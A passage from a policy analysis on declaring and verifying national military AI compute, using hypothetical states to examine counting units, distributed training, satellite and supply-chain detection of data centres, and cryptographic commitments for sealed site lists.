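| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 260,000 | +30% |

Under a cap on chips, Corvia would appear to have disarmed by half. Under a cap on power, nothing would have happened.

The chip market changes fast enough for this to matter within months. Epoch AI reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average TPU shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than three months earlier.

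Power has a practical advantage because organisations are sometimes willing to disclose it. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's disclosure is close to a voluntary totals-only declaration. But the conversion depends on which chips the data centres hold, so a state that wanted to understate its compute could let readers assume its chips were old.

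H100-equivalents avoid the worst of these errors, but they have more than one definition. Scher and colleagues multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. Epoch AI compares peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, and uses the 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode. A chip that matches an H100 on 16-bit numbers but has no 8-bit mode therefore counts as one H100 under the first definition and about half under the second. A state with 100,000 such chips could truthfully declare either 100,000 or about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

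Both definitions measure only speed, which suits training better than running models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* introduces an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore support about 77% more agent work than a year before. If Corvia replaced old chips with new ones at the same pace and kept its total at 200,000, it could run about three-quarters more agents with no change in its declaration.

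H100-equivalents are still the best of the three units for a cap, as long as the treaty includes a conversion table that the parties update whenever a new chip comes out. If the parties are worried about agents, they would need a second figure based on something like Epoch AI's index.

### Regional totals and training across sites

Suppose Corvia also accepts a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents in each of four regions. If a training run had to stay in one region, the largest run Corvia could finish in 90 days would fall from 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP to 3.9 × 10^26. The regional caps would then limit training further than the national total does, because a single run could use only one region's compute instead of the whole country's.

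That protection is disappearing. The most common way to spread a training run over several sites is to give each site a copy of the model and train it on a separate share of the data. After every step, the sites exchange corrections to keep the copies identical. The links between sites must be fast enough to keep the chips from sitting idle.

Companies already train single models across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart the sites were. *ScaleAcross Explorer*, a 2026 Meta paper by Li, Golden and colleagues, describes how the company went from 16,000 chips in one building for Llama 3 to more than 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4. Only 11.3% of the traffic had to cross between buildings. Meta now plans for regions more than 200 kilometres apart, and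 has tested the effect of distance by sending data through up to 500 kilometres of spooled fibre. Microsoft has linked its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they can work on one training job. Its paper *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes this to a shortage of land and power in any one place.

Epoch AI designed a network to estimate how widely a training run could be spread with existing technology. It joins 23 sites in the eastern United States through a ring of fibre 4,800 kilometres long. Each training step takes about five seconds. A signal travels the length of the ring in 24 milliseconds, and with enough fibre the sites can exchange all their corrections in under a quarter of a second. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day run would take at most 105 days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres.

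With links this good, Corvia's four regions could complete the run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in about 95 days, five days longer than without the regional caps.

A newer method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), needs much less fibre because each site trains its copy of the model alone for many steps before reporting how the copy has changed. The version in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) also lets sites work at their own pace, with a central program that merges the reports it has received without waiting for slow or broken sites. In a simulation with eight data centres, this version cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84 (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Google also used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a separate comparison,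 Gemma 4 models trained with the new method scored 64.1% on standard tests, compared with 64.4% for those trained conventionally.

These results make it harder to police distributed training by inspecting cables. Google's links were several times slower than 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the draft treaty treats linked servers as one cluster. The draft's other test, whether chips work on the same jobs, would still cover such a run, but regional totals contain no information about jobs. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on distributed training that could let developers escape monitoring, but Google has already published its method.

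The evidence is still uneven. Meta's runs were very large but used buildings relatively close together, while Google trained across four regions that were far apart, but with a model of 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. NVIDIA comes closest to combining size and distance, having trained a model with 340 billion parameters across data centres that Epoch AI says were 1,000 kilometres apart. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) reports training one model on three supercomputers in Europe and the United States, up to 7,400 kilometres apart and with chips from two makers. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters and was clearly worse at predicting text than one trained at a single site (a perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2, where lower is better). The paper calls the method "operational rather than competitive".

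Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses wherever they can get the power, because distributed runs have more points of failure and are harder to manage. It adds that a future training method could need so much communication that it would only work on a single campus, which would make regional caps somewhat effective again. Corvia's whole fleet would fit on one large site, so it doesn't need to worry about a shortage of power. It would spread its chips out only to make them harder to attack or to get around a regional cap.

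A national total does not have this weakness, because 200,000 chips add up to the same total wherever they are in the country. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* similarly argues that a government could add up a company's chip purchases no matter how many data centres the company divided them among. Distributed training is therefore a reason to prefer national caps to regional ones, and regional figures are better used to inform other governments than to set limits.

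### Whose chips count

A national total can only limit chips that fall inside it. Suppose that Corvia arrived at 200,000 by adding up three groups of H100s. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies own 120,000. They rent another 50,000 all year round from commercial clouds, including 20,000 in an allied country. The last 30,000 represent half of a civilian national laboratory with 60,000 chips, which spends half its time on defence work. Each of these choices is open to argument:

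| Counting rule | Declared total | Most work in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the forces and agencies own | 120,000 | 9.3 × 10^26 |
| Owned and rented | 170,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Owned, rented and half the laboratory | 200,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| The same, on Corvian soil only | 180,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Owned, rented and the whole laboratory | 230,000 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| The same, plus 1 million other commercial chips the state could take over | 1,230,000 | 9.6 × 10^27 |

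Without a treaty rule, Corvia would probably choose the first row. Ownership is easy to document, but it can be almost meaningless as a measure of what an organisation can do. OpenAI has access to perhaps 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI says that OpenAI owns very few of the chips it uses, and counts them as belonging to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. A defence ministry could do the same by selling its chips to a contractor and renting them back. Even state-backed projects can fall outside a count of state property. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", investment that governments outside the United States support to further their national interests, but companies appear to own most of it.

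A declaration that includes rented chips has to specify when they are counted. Suppose that Corvia's army rents an extra 200,000 H100s on 2 January and returns them 90 days later. The army could use them to do another 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP of work, but a declaration of the chips it had on 1 January each year would omit them. Averaging over the year would add only about 49,000 chips to the total, so the declaration would have to give the year's peak as well.

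Cloud companies know these numbers because they bill for them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest enforcing export controls by auditing how much capacity cloud providers supply to each customer, and they rate the likely effectiveness of such audits as medium. No one yet uses audits this way. In Corvia's case the auditor would also learn which companies serve the intelligence agencies, so Corvia would want its own officials to do the audit and pass on only the total.

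The shared laboratory is harder to count, because it may have no chips set aside for military work. National laboratories use the same machines for AI and for traditional scientific computing, and a modern scheduler assigns each job to whichever chips are free. Corvia could count half the chips or half the chip-hours and get the same average, but neither figure would stop the laboratory from giving all 60,000 chips to defence work for three months. Counting all of the laboratory's chips would be cruder but safer, though its scientists would probably object to having their climate models counted as military computing power.

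Commercial chips that a state could take over in a crisis are already a gap in Halvia's declaration, and they matter more under a cap. Corvia could comply with a military cap of 200,000 and then have six times that amount a week after its parliament passed an emergency law. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud and internet companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the civilian reserve is probably very large in the countries where they operate.

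Corvia could avoid having to separate military AI chips from civilian ones by declaring every AI chip in the country. Transfers between ministries and companies would then not change the total, but rivals would lose the military figure, which is the number they most want, and would learn less about the armed forces. A cap on the national total would also cap the whole AI industry, which Corvia would accept only if it feared AI more than its rivals. Without a cap, declaring both the national and military figures is useful because the difference between them shows how many chips the military could add in a crisis.

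### What a true total does constrain

Suppose Corvia's figure is true and covers every machine its forces and agencies can use. Some limits then hold regardless of what the chips are doing. The fleet can perform at most about 1.3 × 10^28 8-bit FLOP in a year, even at peak speed, and about half that in practice. Computing time spent on one task is also unavailable for others. If Corvia needs 70% of its chips to run the models its forces rely on every day, it has 60,000 left for training, enough for a 90-day run of about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. But other governments would not know that percentage, and Corvia could suspend some of the daily work if a new model mattered more.

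A series of true totals also limits how fast a state can expand without others noticing. If Corvia had grown as fast as the world's computing power, 2.6-fold a year, its total would have risen from 200,000 to 520,000 in a year. A rule that allowed growth of 20% a year would hold it to 240,000. Such a rule might be easier to negotiate than a fixed ceiling, because no state would have to give up chips already in use, and it would target what rivals probably fear most, a sudden expansion.

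A state with access to the supply of new chips could quickly exceed a total of 200,000. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom ships that much computing power in TPUs every nine days. A single American data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. Not every country could build up so fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's executive council limit the yearly production of AI chips, so that no state could stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving the agreement. A cap on holdings also helps prevent this by limiting how much computing power a state starts with.

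The number of chips Corvia starts with matters most for very large runs. With 200,000 chips, Corvia would need 19 months for a run of 10^28 FLOP, so its rivals would have more than a year to respond if they learned of the plan early. With a million chips, it would need 116 days. Under a yearly count, Corvia could install the other 800,000 chips on 2 January, finish the run before the end of April and sell the chips by Christmas, and its declarations before and after the run would both be accurate. A count every 90 days would include the new chips about a month before the run was complete.

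## Checking a total from outside

Corvia's rivals would have to check its declared total without a list of sites or permission to enter any. They could search for data centres by satellite, estimate how many chips the power and cooling equipment can support, or add up the chips Corvia could have obtained and subtract those in civilian use. These methods would probably reveal a secret complex of 100,000 chips, but probably not that a large country that declared 150,000 H100-equivalents for military use really had 300,000.

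### What satellites show

AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits on the roof or the ground outside. Analysts look for these cooling units, which have fans on top, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the combination distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse or factory. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out are still visible.

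Most of these features are visible in satellite images whose pixels each cover 50 centimetres of ground or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The fans on smaller cooling units are visible only with pixels under 30 centimetres. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, which are enough to track land clearing and roof construction.

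Satellites are better at tracking construction than at monitoring a finished site. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati company, announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, although the company's permits covered only 15. In both cases the analysts had a specific claim to test and knew the site's address, which a declaration of totals alone would not give them.

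Thermal images might show whether a building is in use. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to have distinctive heat signatures. The Federation's study used only ordinary images and suggests testing thermal ones next. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that can pick out heat sources as small as 3.5 metres across. Ordinary images sometimes give a hint too. Epoch AI judged that a building at Huawei's Horinger site was operating in August 2026, partly because its spinning cooling-tower fans left coloured smears in the image.

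Images of a data centre don't show who is using its chips, so they wouldn't reveal that an army had rented half of a commercial site. Even for commercial data centres, Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know which company is the customer, because the contracts are often secret. Outsiders could therefore check a total for all the AI chips in a country more easily than a total for the chips its military uses.

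### How small a site outsiders can find

Scher and colleagues give rough judgements of how hard it is to find data centres of different sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten explain why the smaller ones are harder, mostly by looking at how their owners cool them:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large buildings and power connections | Easy |
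| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants on a fairly small building | Probably relatively easy |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Difficult |

A cluster of 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small looks odd. A cluster of 1,000 chips doesn't stand out, because ordinary offices and supermarkets have the same cooling equipment.

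The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but some large sites lack the usual signs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

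Searching a whole country is also much harder than recognising a data centre in a picture. Suppose a program scans 50,000 large buildings in Corvia and wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would have to investigate 500 false alarms along with any real sites. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that imagery alone can reliably find even very large data centres if nobody knows where to look.

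Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, company announcements and its own earlier research, then uses satellite images and permits to confirm and measure what it has found. Its coverage has grown quickly, from the 15% of leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported to an estimated 46% of deployed computing capacity on 3 December 2026. But the 90% range for that estimate is 30% to 79%, so Epoch AI is quite unsure how much it is missing. A defence ministry would also publish far fewer announcements and permits than a company.

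### From cooling fans to chips

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size in two steps:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power needed per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

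In theory, the cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, although Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

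Substations provide a second estimate. At Colossus, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. The Federation's analyst saw a second substation of about the same size and inferred that it could supply about the same amount, which the utility's later announcements confirmed. The site's cooling equipment gave a much wider range of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300.

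Converting power to chips adds another large error, because some chips do much more work per watt than others. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that site at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceX's newer data centre at 1,112,000 on 946 megawatts, or about 1,180 per megawatt.

Suppose foreign analysts estimate that a Corvian site has 100 megawatts of IT power. The true figure is probably between 70 and 140. The site could then support anywhere from about 33,000 H100-equivalents (70 megawatts with chips like Horinger's) to about 165,000 (140 megawatts with chips like those at Colossus 2). Analysts who knew which chips Corvia was using could narrow this fivefold range to about twofold.

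Adding up estimates for several sites makes the total more accurate, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the errors are independent, the combined power estimate for ten similar sites will usually be within about 11% of the truth. But a wrong assumption about the type of chip would shift all ten estimates in the same direction.

Electricity records could in principle reveal sites that satellites miss, since AI data centres tend to draw steady power day and night. But smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit industrial sites with unusually high consumption. Without visits, outsiders would have to rely on the power lines and substations visible from space, because a foreign utility would be unlikely to share its customers' bills.

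These methods can test an inflated claim when the site's location is public. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling at a data centre whose owner claimed a gigawatt of capacity.

### Chips obtained minus chips accounted for

The third method ignores buildings and does the accounts instead:

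military chips = chips made at home, imported or rented abroad − chips in civilian use − chips that have stopped working

Imports here include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents a database that uses customs and production data to estimate how many AI chips are in each country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does the first half of the calculation for China in more detail, including chips that customs records miss:

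| Source of China's computing power | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the companies that sell the chips publish financial reports. Chinese chipmakers also report sales, but their chips' performance in practice is less certain. The estimates for rented chips and for chips smuggled in 2025 come from simulations that draw each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and add up the results.

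A single news story can change such a simulation substantially. When the Super Micro smuggling case became public, ChinaTalk's central estimate of computing power smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. The increase of 72,000 is almost half of a hypothetical military total of 150,000.

ChinaTalk's overall range is wider than it needs to be. It runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high figures, as if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4.0 million, which is still a range of 1.8 million.

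In a companion article, Nick Corvino started from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models and reached nearly the same central figure. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

Estimates also differ because of counting rules. ChinaTalk's figure is about 14% of a world total of 20 million, far above Epoch AI's 5%, mostly because it includes smuggled chips, rented capacity and Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei.

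China has released national totals, which outsiders can compare with these estimates. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites 788 exaFLOP/s for June 2025, measured on 16-bit numbers, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. (An exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second.) One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaFLOP/s by the end of the year, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if it also refers to 16-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's own estimate, excluding chips rented abroad, is 1.8 million.

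The two figures for the end of 2025 are surprisingly close. But if both official figures use the same counting rules, China's capacity doubled in six months, whereas the market research firm IDC had projected growth of about a third. The doubling could be real, or officials could have started counting more machines. Outsiders can therefore judge the official total plausible but cannot confirm it.

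### Why subtraction fails for a small military share

Suppose that China declared a military total of 150,000 H100-equivalents but really had 300,000. To detect the lie by subtraction, a rival would need to know how much computing power Chinese civilians use. Even if it knew this to be exactly 2.65 million, subtracting that from ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for China's total computing power would leave a military total anywhere between minus 850,000 and plus 2.15 million. Both 150,000 and 300,000 are well inside that range.

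Even the range for legal imports, the part that ChinaTalk knows best, is 175,000 wide. The whole lie would fit inside it.

In general, the percentage error in the military figure is the percentage error in the national total divided by the military's share:

| Military share of the national total | Error in the military figure if the national total is off by 10% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 200% |
| 10% | 100% |
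| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% |

Subtraction therefore works best for a country that imports all its AI chips from a few suppliers and whose armed forces own most of them. It works worst for the United States and China, which have large civilian industries. For them, the national estimate mainly sets a ceiling on the military total, because the armed forces can't have more chips than the whole country can use.

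To tell whether China's national-security compute is 150,000 or 300,000 H100-equivalents, outsiders would need to know both the national total and civilian use to within a few percent. ChinaTalk suggests several ways to improve these estimates. American cloud companies could report how much capacity they supply to Chinese customers, though the four largest all declined to tell ChinaTalk. Nvidia could tell the US government who uses its chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Several Chinese chipmakers plan to sell shares to the public, and their prospectuses should show how many chips they have shipped. Independent tests of Huawei's chips would make the conversion into H100-equivalents more accurate.

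These measures would narrow the national range, but most would do little to show which chips belong to the army. To learn that, a rival would need sales records that name each buyer. Epoch AI currently puts all Chinese customers in a single group. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain records as very useful for international checks even on clusters of 16 chips, but their proposed treaty would let inspectors see samples of the records. Without a treaty, Corvia's rivals would have only the records of companies in their own countries.

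### When the state itself hides the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. For each task, they ask how small a cluster can get before the available methods stop working. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings, while the other two tasks involve chips that inspectors already know about.

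A government can hide computing sites more easily than a company can, because it can close its airspace to foreign aircraft, refuse to share electricity records or generate its own power. Satellites don't need its permission, but they work less well against deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Corvia could therefore have an undeclared site with up to half as much compute as its declared total of 200,000 H100-equivalents.

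Other kinds of intelligence only partly fill the gap. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because most of the data that chips exchange during training stays on the site's internal network. Vibration sensors can help with underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

Sales figures set a rough upper limit on how many chips anyone could hide. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of these, leaving around a million worldwide, and no secret cluster could be larger than that. The limit is too high to be much use against Corvia, and it doesn't cover chips whose registered owner lets the army use them.

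They also don't model how the United States and China would check each other, which is probably the most important case. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and public sources less robust than the six main methods they recommend, and treat them as supplements. One of those six is national intelligence, which a government may be able to use without its rival's cooperation. They say its effectiveness is unclear and that third parties would struggle to verify the results. For example, a government might learn from a spy that Corvia's total was false but be unable to convince its allies without exposing the spy.

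### Nuclear checks without inspectors

The end of New START led some nuclear specialists to look for ways to verify limits without on-site inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits but replace inspections with "cooperative technical means". Each side would use its own satellites to count the other's weapons, and would take agreed steps to make its own weapons easier to count. The Cold War's SALT II agreement also relied largely on satellites and other national intelligence, and commercial satellites have become far better since then.

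The plan deals only with nuclear weapons, but most of its steps have some counterpart for data centres:

| Step in the nuclear plan | Possible counterpart for data centres | Would Corvia have to identify sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange data and notify changes | List sites and announce new halls | Yes |
| Don't interfere with the other side's satellites | Don't cover cooling units and substations | No |
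| Open silo doors as a satellite passes | Leave a new hall without a roof until a satellite has photographed its layout | Yes |
| Put codes on bombers and mobile launchers | Paint codes on roofs | Yes |
| Count each weapon by an agreed rule | Count each megawatt as the most chips it could support | Yes |

The promise not to interfere with satellites is the easiest to combine with a declaration that gives only a total. Corvia could agree to keep its cooling equipment in the open without saying where it is. This would still make the sites easier to find, so Corvia's generals might see the promise as another way of disclosing them.

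There is some precedent for photographing halls during construction. The Federation's study of data centres notes that images of a building's foundations may show how many rows of computers it will hold. But this would work only for new buildings, and a state can later replace the computers without removing the roof, whereas a missile silo's door can be opened again for each inspection.

Counting rules would help most with the uncertainty about chip types. Under the nuclear plan, Russia could display the objects on top of a missile for a satellite to photograph. The image could not distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would set an upper limit on the number of warheads. Similarly, if Halvia identified all its military data centres and they had 40 megawatts of IT power, a counting rule could use Colossus 2's ratio to set a limit of about 47,000 H100-equivalents, close to Halvia's declared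 40,000. With chips like Horinger's, the centres would hold only 19,000, and a government with old chips might object to a rule that credited it with more than twice its real capacity.

The nuclear plan omits inspectors but keeps the exchange of data, and most of its other steps depend on that exchange. A totals-only declaration omits both. The plan is therefore better evidence for a site register without inspections than for a bare total.

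### Which lies would show

Suppose Halvia declares 40,000 H100-equivalents but has 200,000. If the extra 160,000 are in one new complex, the complex needs about 160 megawatts and satellites would very probably see it. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from planning to operation, so Halvia's neighbour could well notice the site before the chips were running. The neighbour would still have to show that the site was military, which would be easier for a complex inside an army base than for one in a business park.

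If Halvia spread the same 160,000 chips over 160 sites, satellites would probably miss most of them. Foreign suppliers' records might reveal the extra chips if Halvia imported them, but not if it made them in its own factories.

Outsiders might also miss a large increase at a site they already knew about. If Huawei replaced the chips at Horinger with ones as efficient as those at Colossus 2, and the cooling system could handle them, the site would go from 81,000 H100-equivalents to about 200,000 on the same 170 megawatts. Satellite images might show only some extra lorries. The neighbour would do better to track which chips Halvia could buy. Satellite images of Halvia would also miss capacity rented abroad, though the cloud companies supplying it would have records.

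An inflated total would still be harder to disprove than one that was too low, but supply records would limit how far Halvia could exaggerate. Its neighbour could reject a claim of 2 million if Halvia had imported and made only 500,000 chips, none much faster than an H100. The neighbour probably couldn't disprove a claim of 80,000 if the true total was 40,000.

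## Fixing undisclosed site data now so that it can be checked later

Halvia's neighbour can't tell whether a declared 40,000 H100-equivalents is really 80,000, because it has no site list to compare with what it finds. Halvia could keep its list secret but still commit to the contents by publishing, with its total, a short code that depends on every detail of the list. Cryptographers call such a code a commitment. It reveals nothing about the sites, but if Halvia opens part of the list in 2031, anyone can check that the same details were in it in 2027. The check can't show whether those details were true.

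### Sealing one entry

A hash function turns any file into a code of fixed length, such as 256 bits (64 characters when written out). The same file always gives the same code, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from a code to the file, or find two files with the same code.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) uses hash functions to seal declarations of secret weapons sites. In its example, the United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to target them if talks collapsed.

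Suppose Halvia hashed the entry "valley, 3,000 H100s" and published the code. Its neighbour could work out the entry by hashing guesses until one matched the code. Trying 150,000 places with 100,000 possible quantities each means computing 15 billion codes, which a modern graphics card can do in under a minute. Halvia therefore adds a secret random number to the entry before hashing it. If that number is 256 bits long, each guess has about 10^77 variants, far too many to try. To reveal the entry later, Halvia hands over the text and the random number, and the neighbour hashes them and compares the result with the published code.

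Philippe and colleagues also include a random number supplied by the other side, which proves that the host made the code after receiving the number, so Halvia couldn't pass off a code it had prepared years before.

### A tree that covers the whole map

With a single code for the whole list, Halvia could reveal only the whole list or nothing. Philippe and colleagues solve this with a tree of codes. Each leaf at the bottom holds the code for one site. A computer hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code remains, called the root. Halvia publishes the root. To reveal one site, it supplies that site's entry and random number, along with one neighbouring code from each level of the tree. Outsiders use these to recompute the path to the root, and the other sites stay hidden.

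The tree has a leaf for every point on a map grid, including points with no site. With points one minute of latitude and longitude apart (about 1.9 by 1.4 kilometres), the North Korean grid has 151,200 points, which fit in a tree with 18 levels. Most leaves contain a sealed statement that nothing is there. The host can therefore prove, without revealing anything about the rest of the map, that it did not declare a site at a particular point.

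Each entry also has layers, which Halvia could open at different times:

| Step | What the neighbour learns |
|---|---|
| Publication in 2027 | The total of 40,000 H100-equivalents and the root |
| Halvia opens a site's outer layer | Coordinates, type of facility and status |
| Halvia opens the inner layer before an inspection | Chip types, quantities and serial numbers |
| Inspectors visit | Whether the entry matches the building |

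If relations broke down after ten openings, the neighbour would know ten sites instead of the whole list. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might want to start with sites the United States already knew about. Halvia would probably want to do the same, but its neighbour would learn the least from those openings.

The mathematics doesn't force Halvia to keep opening entries. It could refuse in 2031, as Russia stopped supplying New START data in 2023, and its neighbour would be left with a code it couldn't read. An agreement would need a fixed schedule of openings, so that a refusal would clearly be a violation.

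### Warhead passports

The escrow records a single moment. Halvia replaces about a fifth of its chips every year, so its sealed list would soon be out of date. This is less of a problem in the North Korean plan, because the country would agree not to move weapons between sites.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), by Neil Perry and Daniil Zhukov, describes a way to seal changes as they happen. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries that record its location and condition, the work done on it and the people responsible. Each entry is sealed as a code and contains the previous entry's code, so the owner can't change an earlier entry without breaking the chain. The codes look unrelated to outsiders, who can't tell how many warheads they describe. At agreed intervals, the other side picks some codes and asks the owner to open particular fields.

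The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof with each update. This small piece of data shows that hidden information obeys a rule, without revealing the information. A rule might require a certain rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delayed the train, the owner would have to flag an exception and explain it. In tests on a rented server, each proof took about 33 minutes to make and less than 25 milliseconds to check.

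Perry and Zhukov's system grew out of a 2021 proposal from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Perry and Zhukov note that the physicist Richard Garwin had the basic idea much earlier, proposing in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use cryptographic commitments to declare and verify their conventional forces in Europe. The treaty that NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed that year instead relied on governments openly exchanging lists of units.

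Passports for chips would be practical but a little slow. Reporting every replacement separately would mean more than 50 updates a day, and at 33 minutes per proof, one server would need over 27 hours to process a day's updates. Halvia could use two servers or report chips in batches. Storage would not be a problem, because 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up only about 22 gigabytes.

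A bigger difficulty is that the sealed data may be false. Perry and Zhukov would draw on the American and Russian warhead inventories, which they expect to be accurate partly because a state that kept false records might lose track of its own weapons. This argument is weaker for chips. Losing 500 chips wastes money but doesn't put a nuclear weapon within reach of terrorists, so a ministry can keep a second, false inventory of chips at much less risk.

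### Forty sites that add up to 40,000

Suppose Halvia seals a list of 40 numbered sites and declares a total of 40,000 H100-equivalents. Its neighbour would want proof that the sealed entries add up to that figure. Without that proof, Halvia could seal an accurate list that added up to 90,000. Inspectors would find every entry they opened correct, and might need years to open enough entries to show that the total exceeded 40,000.

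A standard technique, the Pedersen commitment, lets outsiders add sealed numbers. For each site, Halvia publishes a code:

C = g^x × h^r

Here x is the site's capacity and r is a secret random number. The two sides agree in advance on the public numbers g and h, and do all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime. When the neighbour multiplies the 40 codes together, the exponents add, giving g^(sum of capacities) × h^(sum of random numbers). Halvia then reveals only the sum of its random numbers, R. If the product equals g^40,000 × h^R, the sealed capacities add up to 40,000. The neighbour learns that there are 40 sites, but nothing about any single one.

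Halvia could cheat by inventing a site with a capacity of minus 50,000, which would let the other 39 together hold 90,000. It would also have to prove that each entry lies in a sensible range, such as 16 to 40,000, and existing zero-knowledge proofs can do this.

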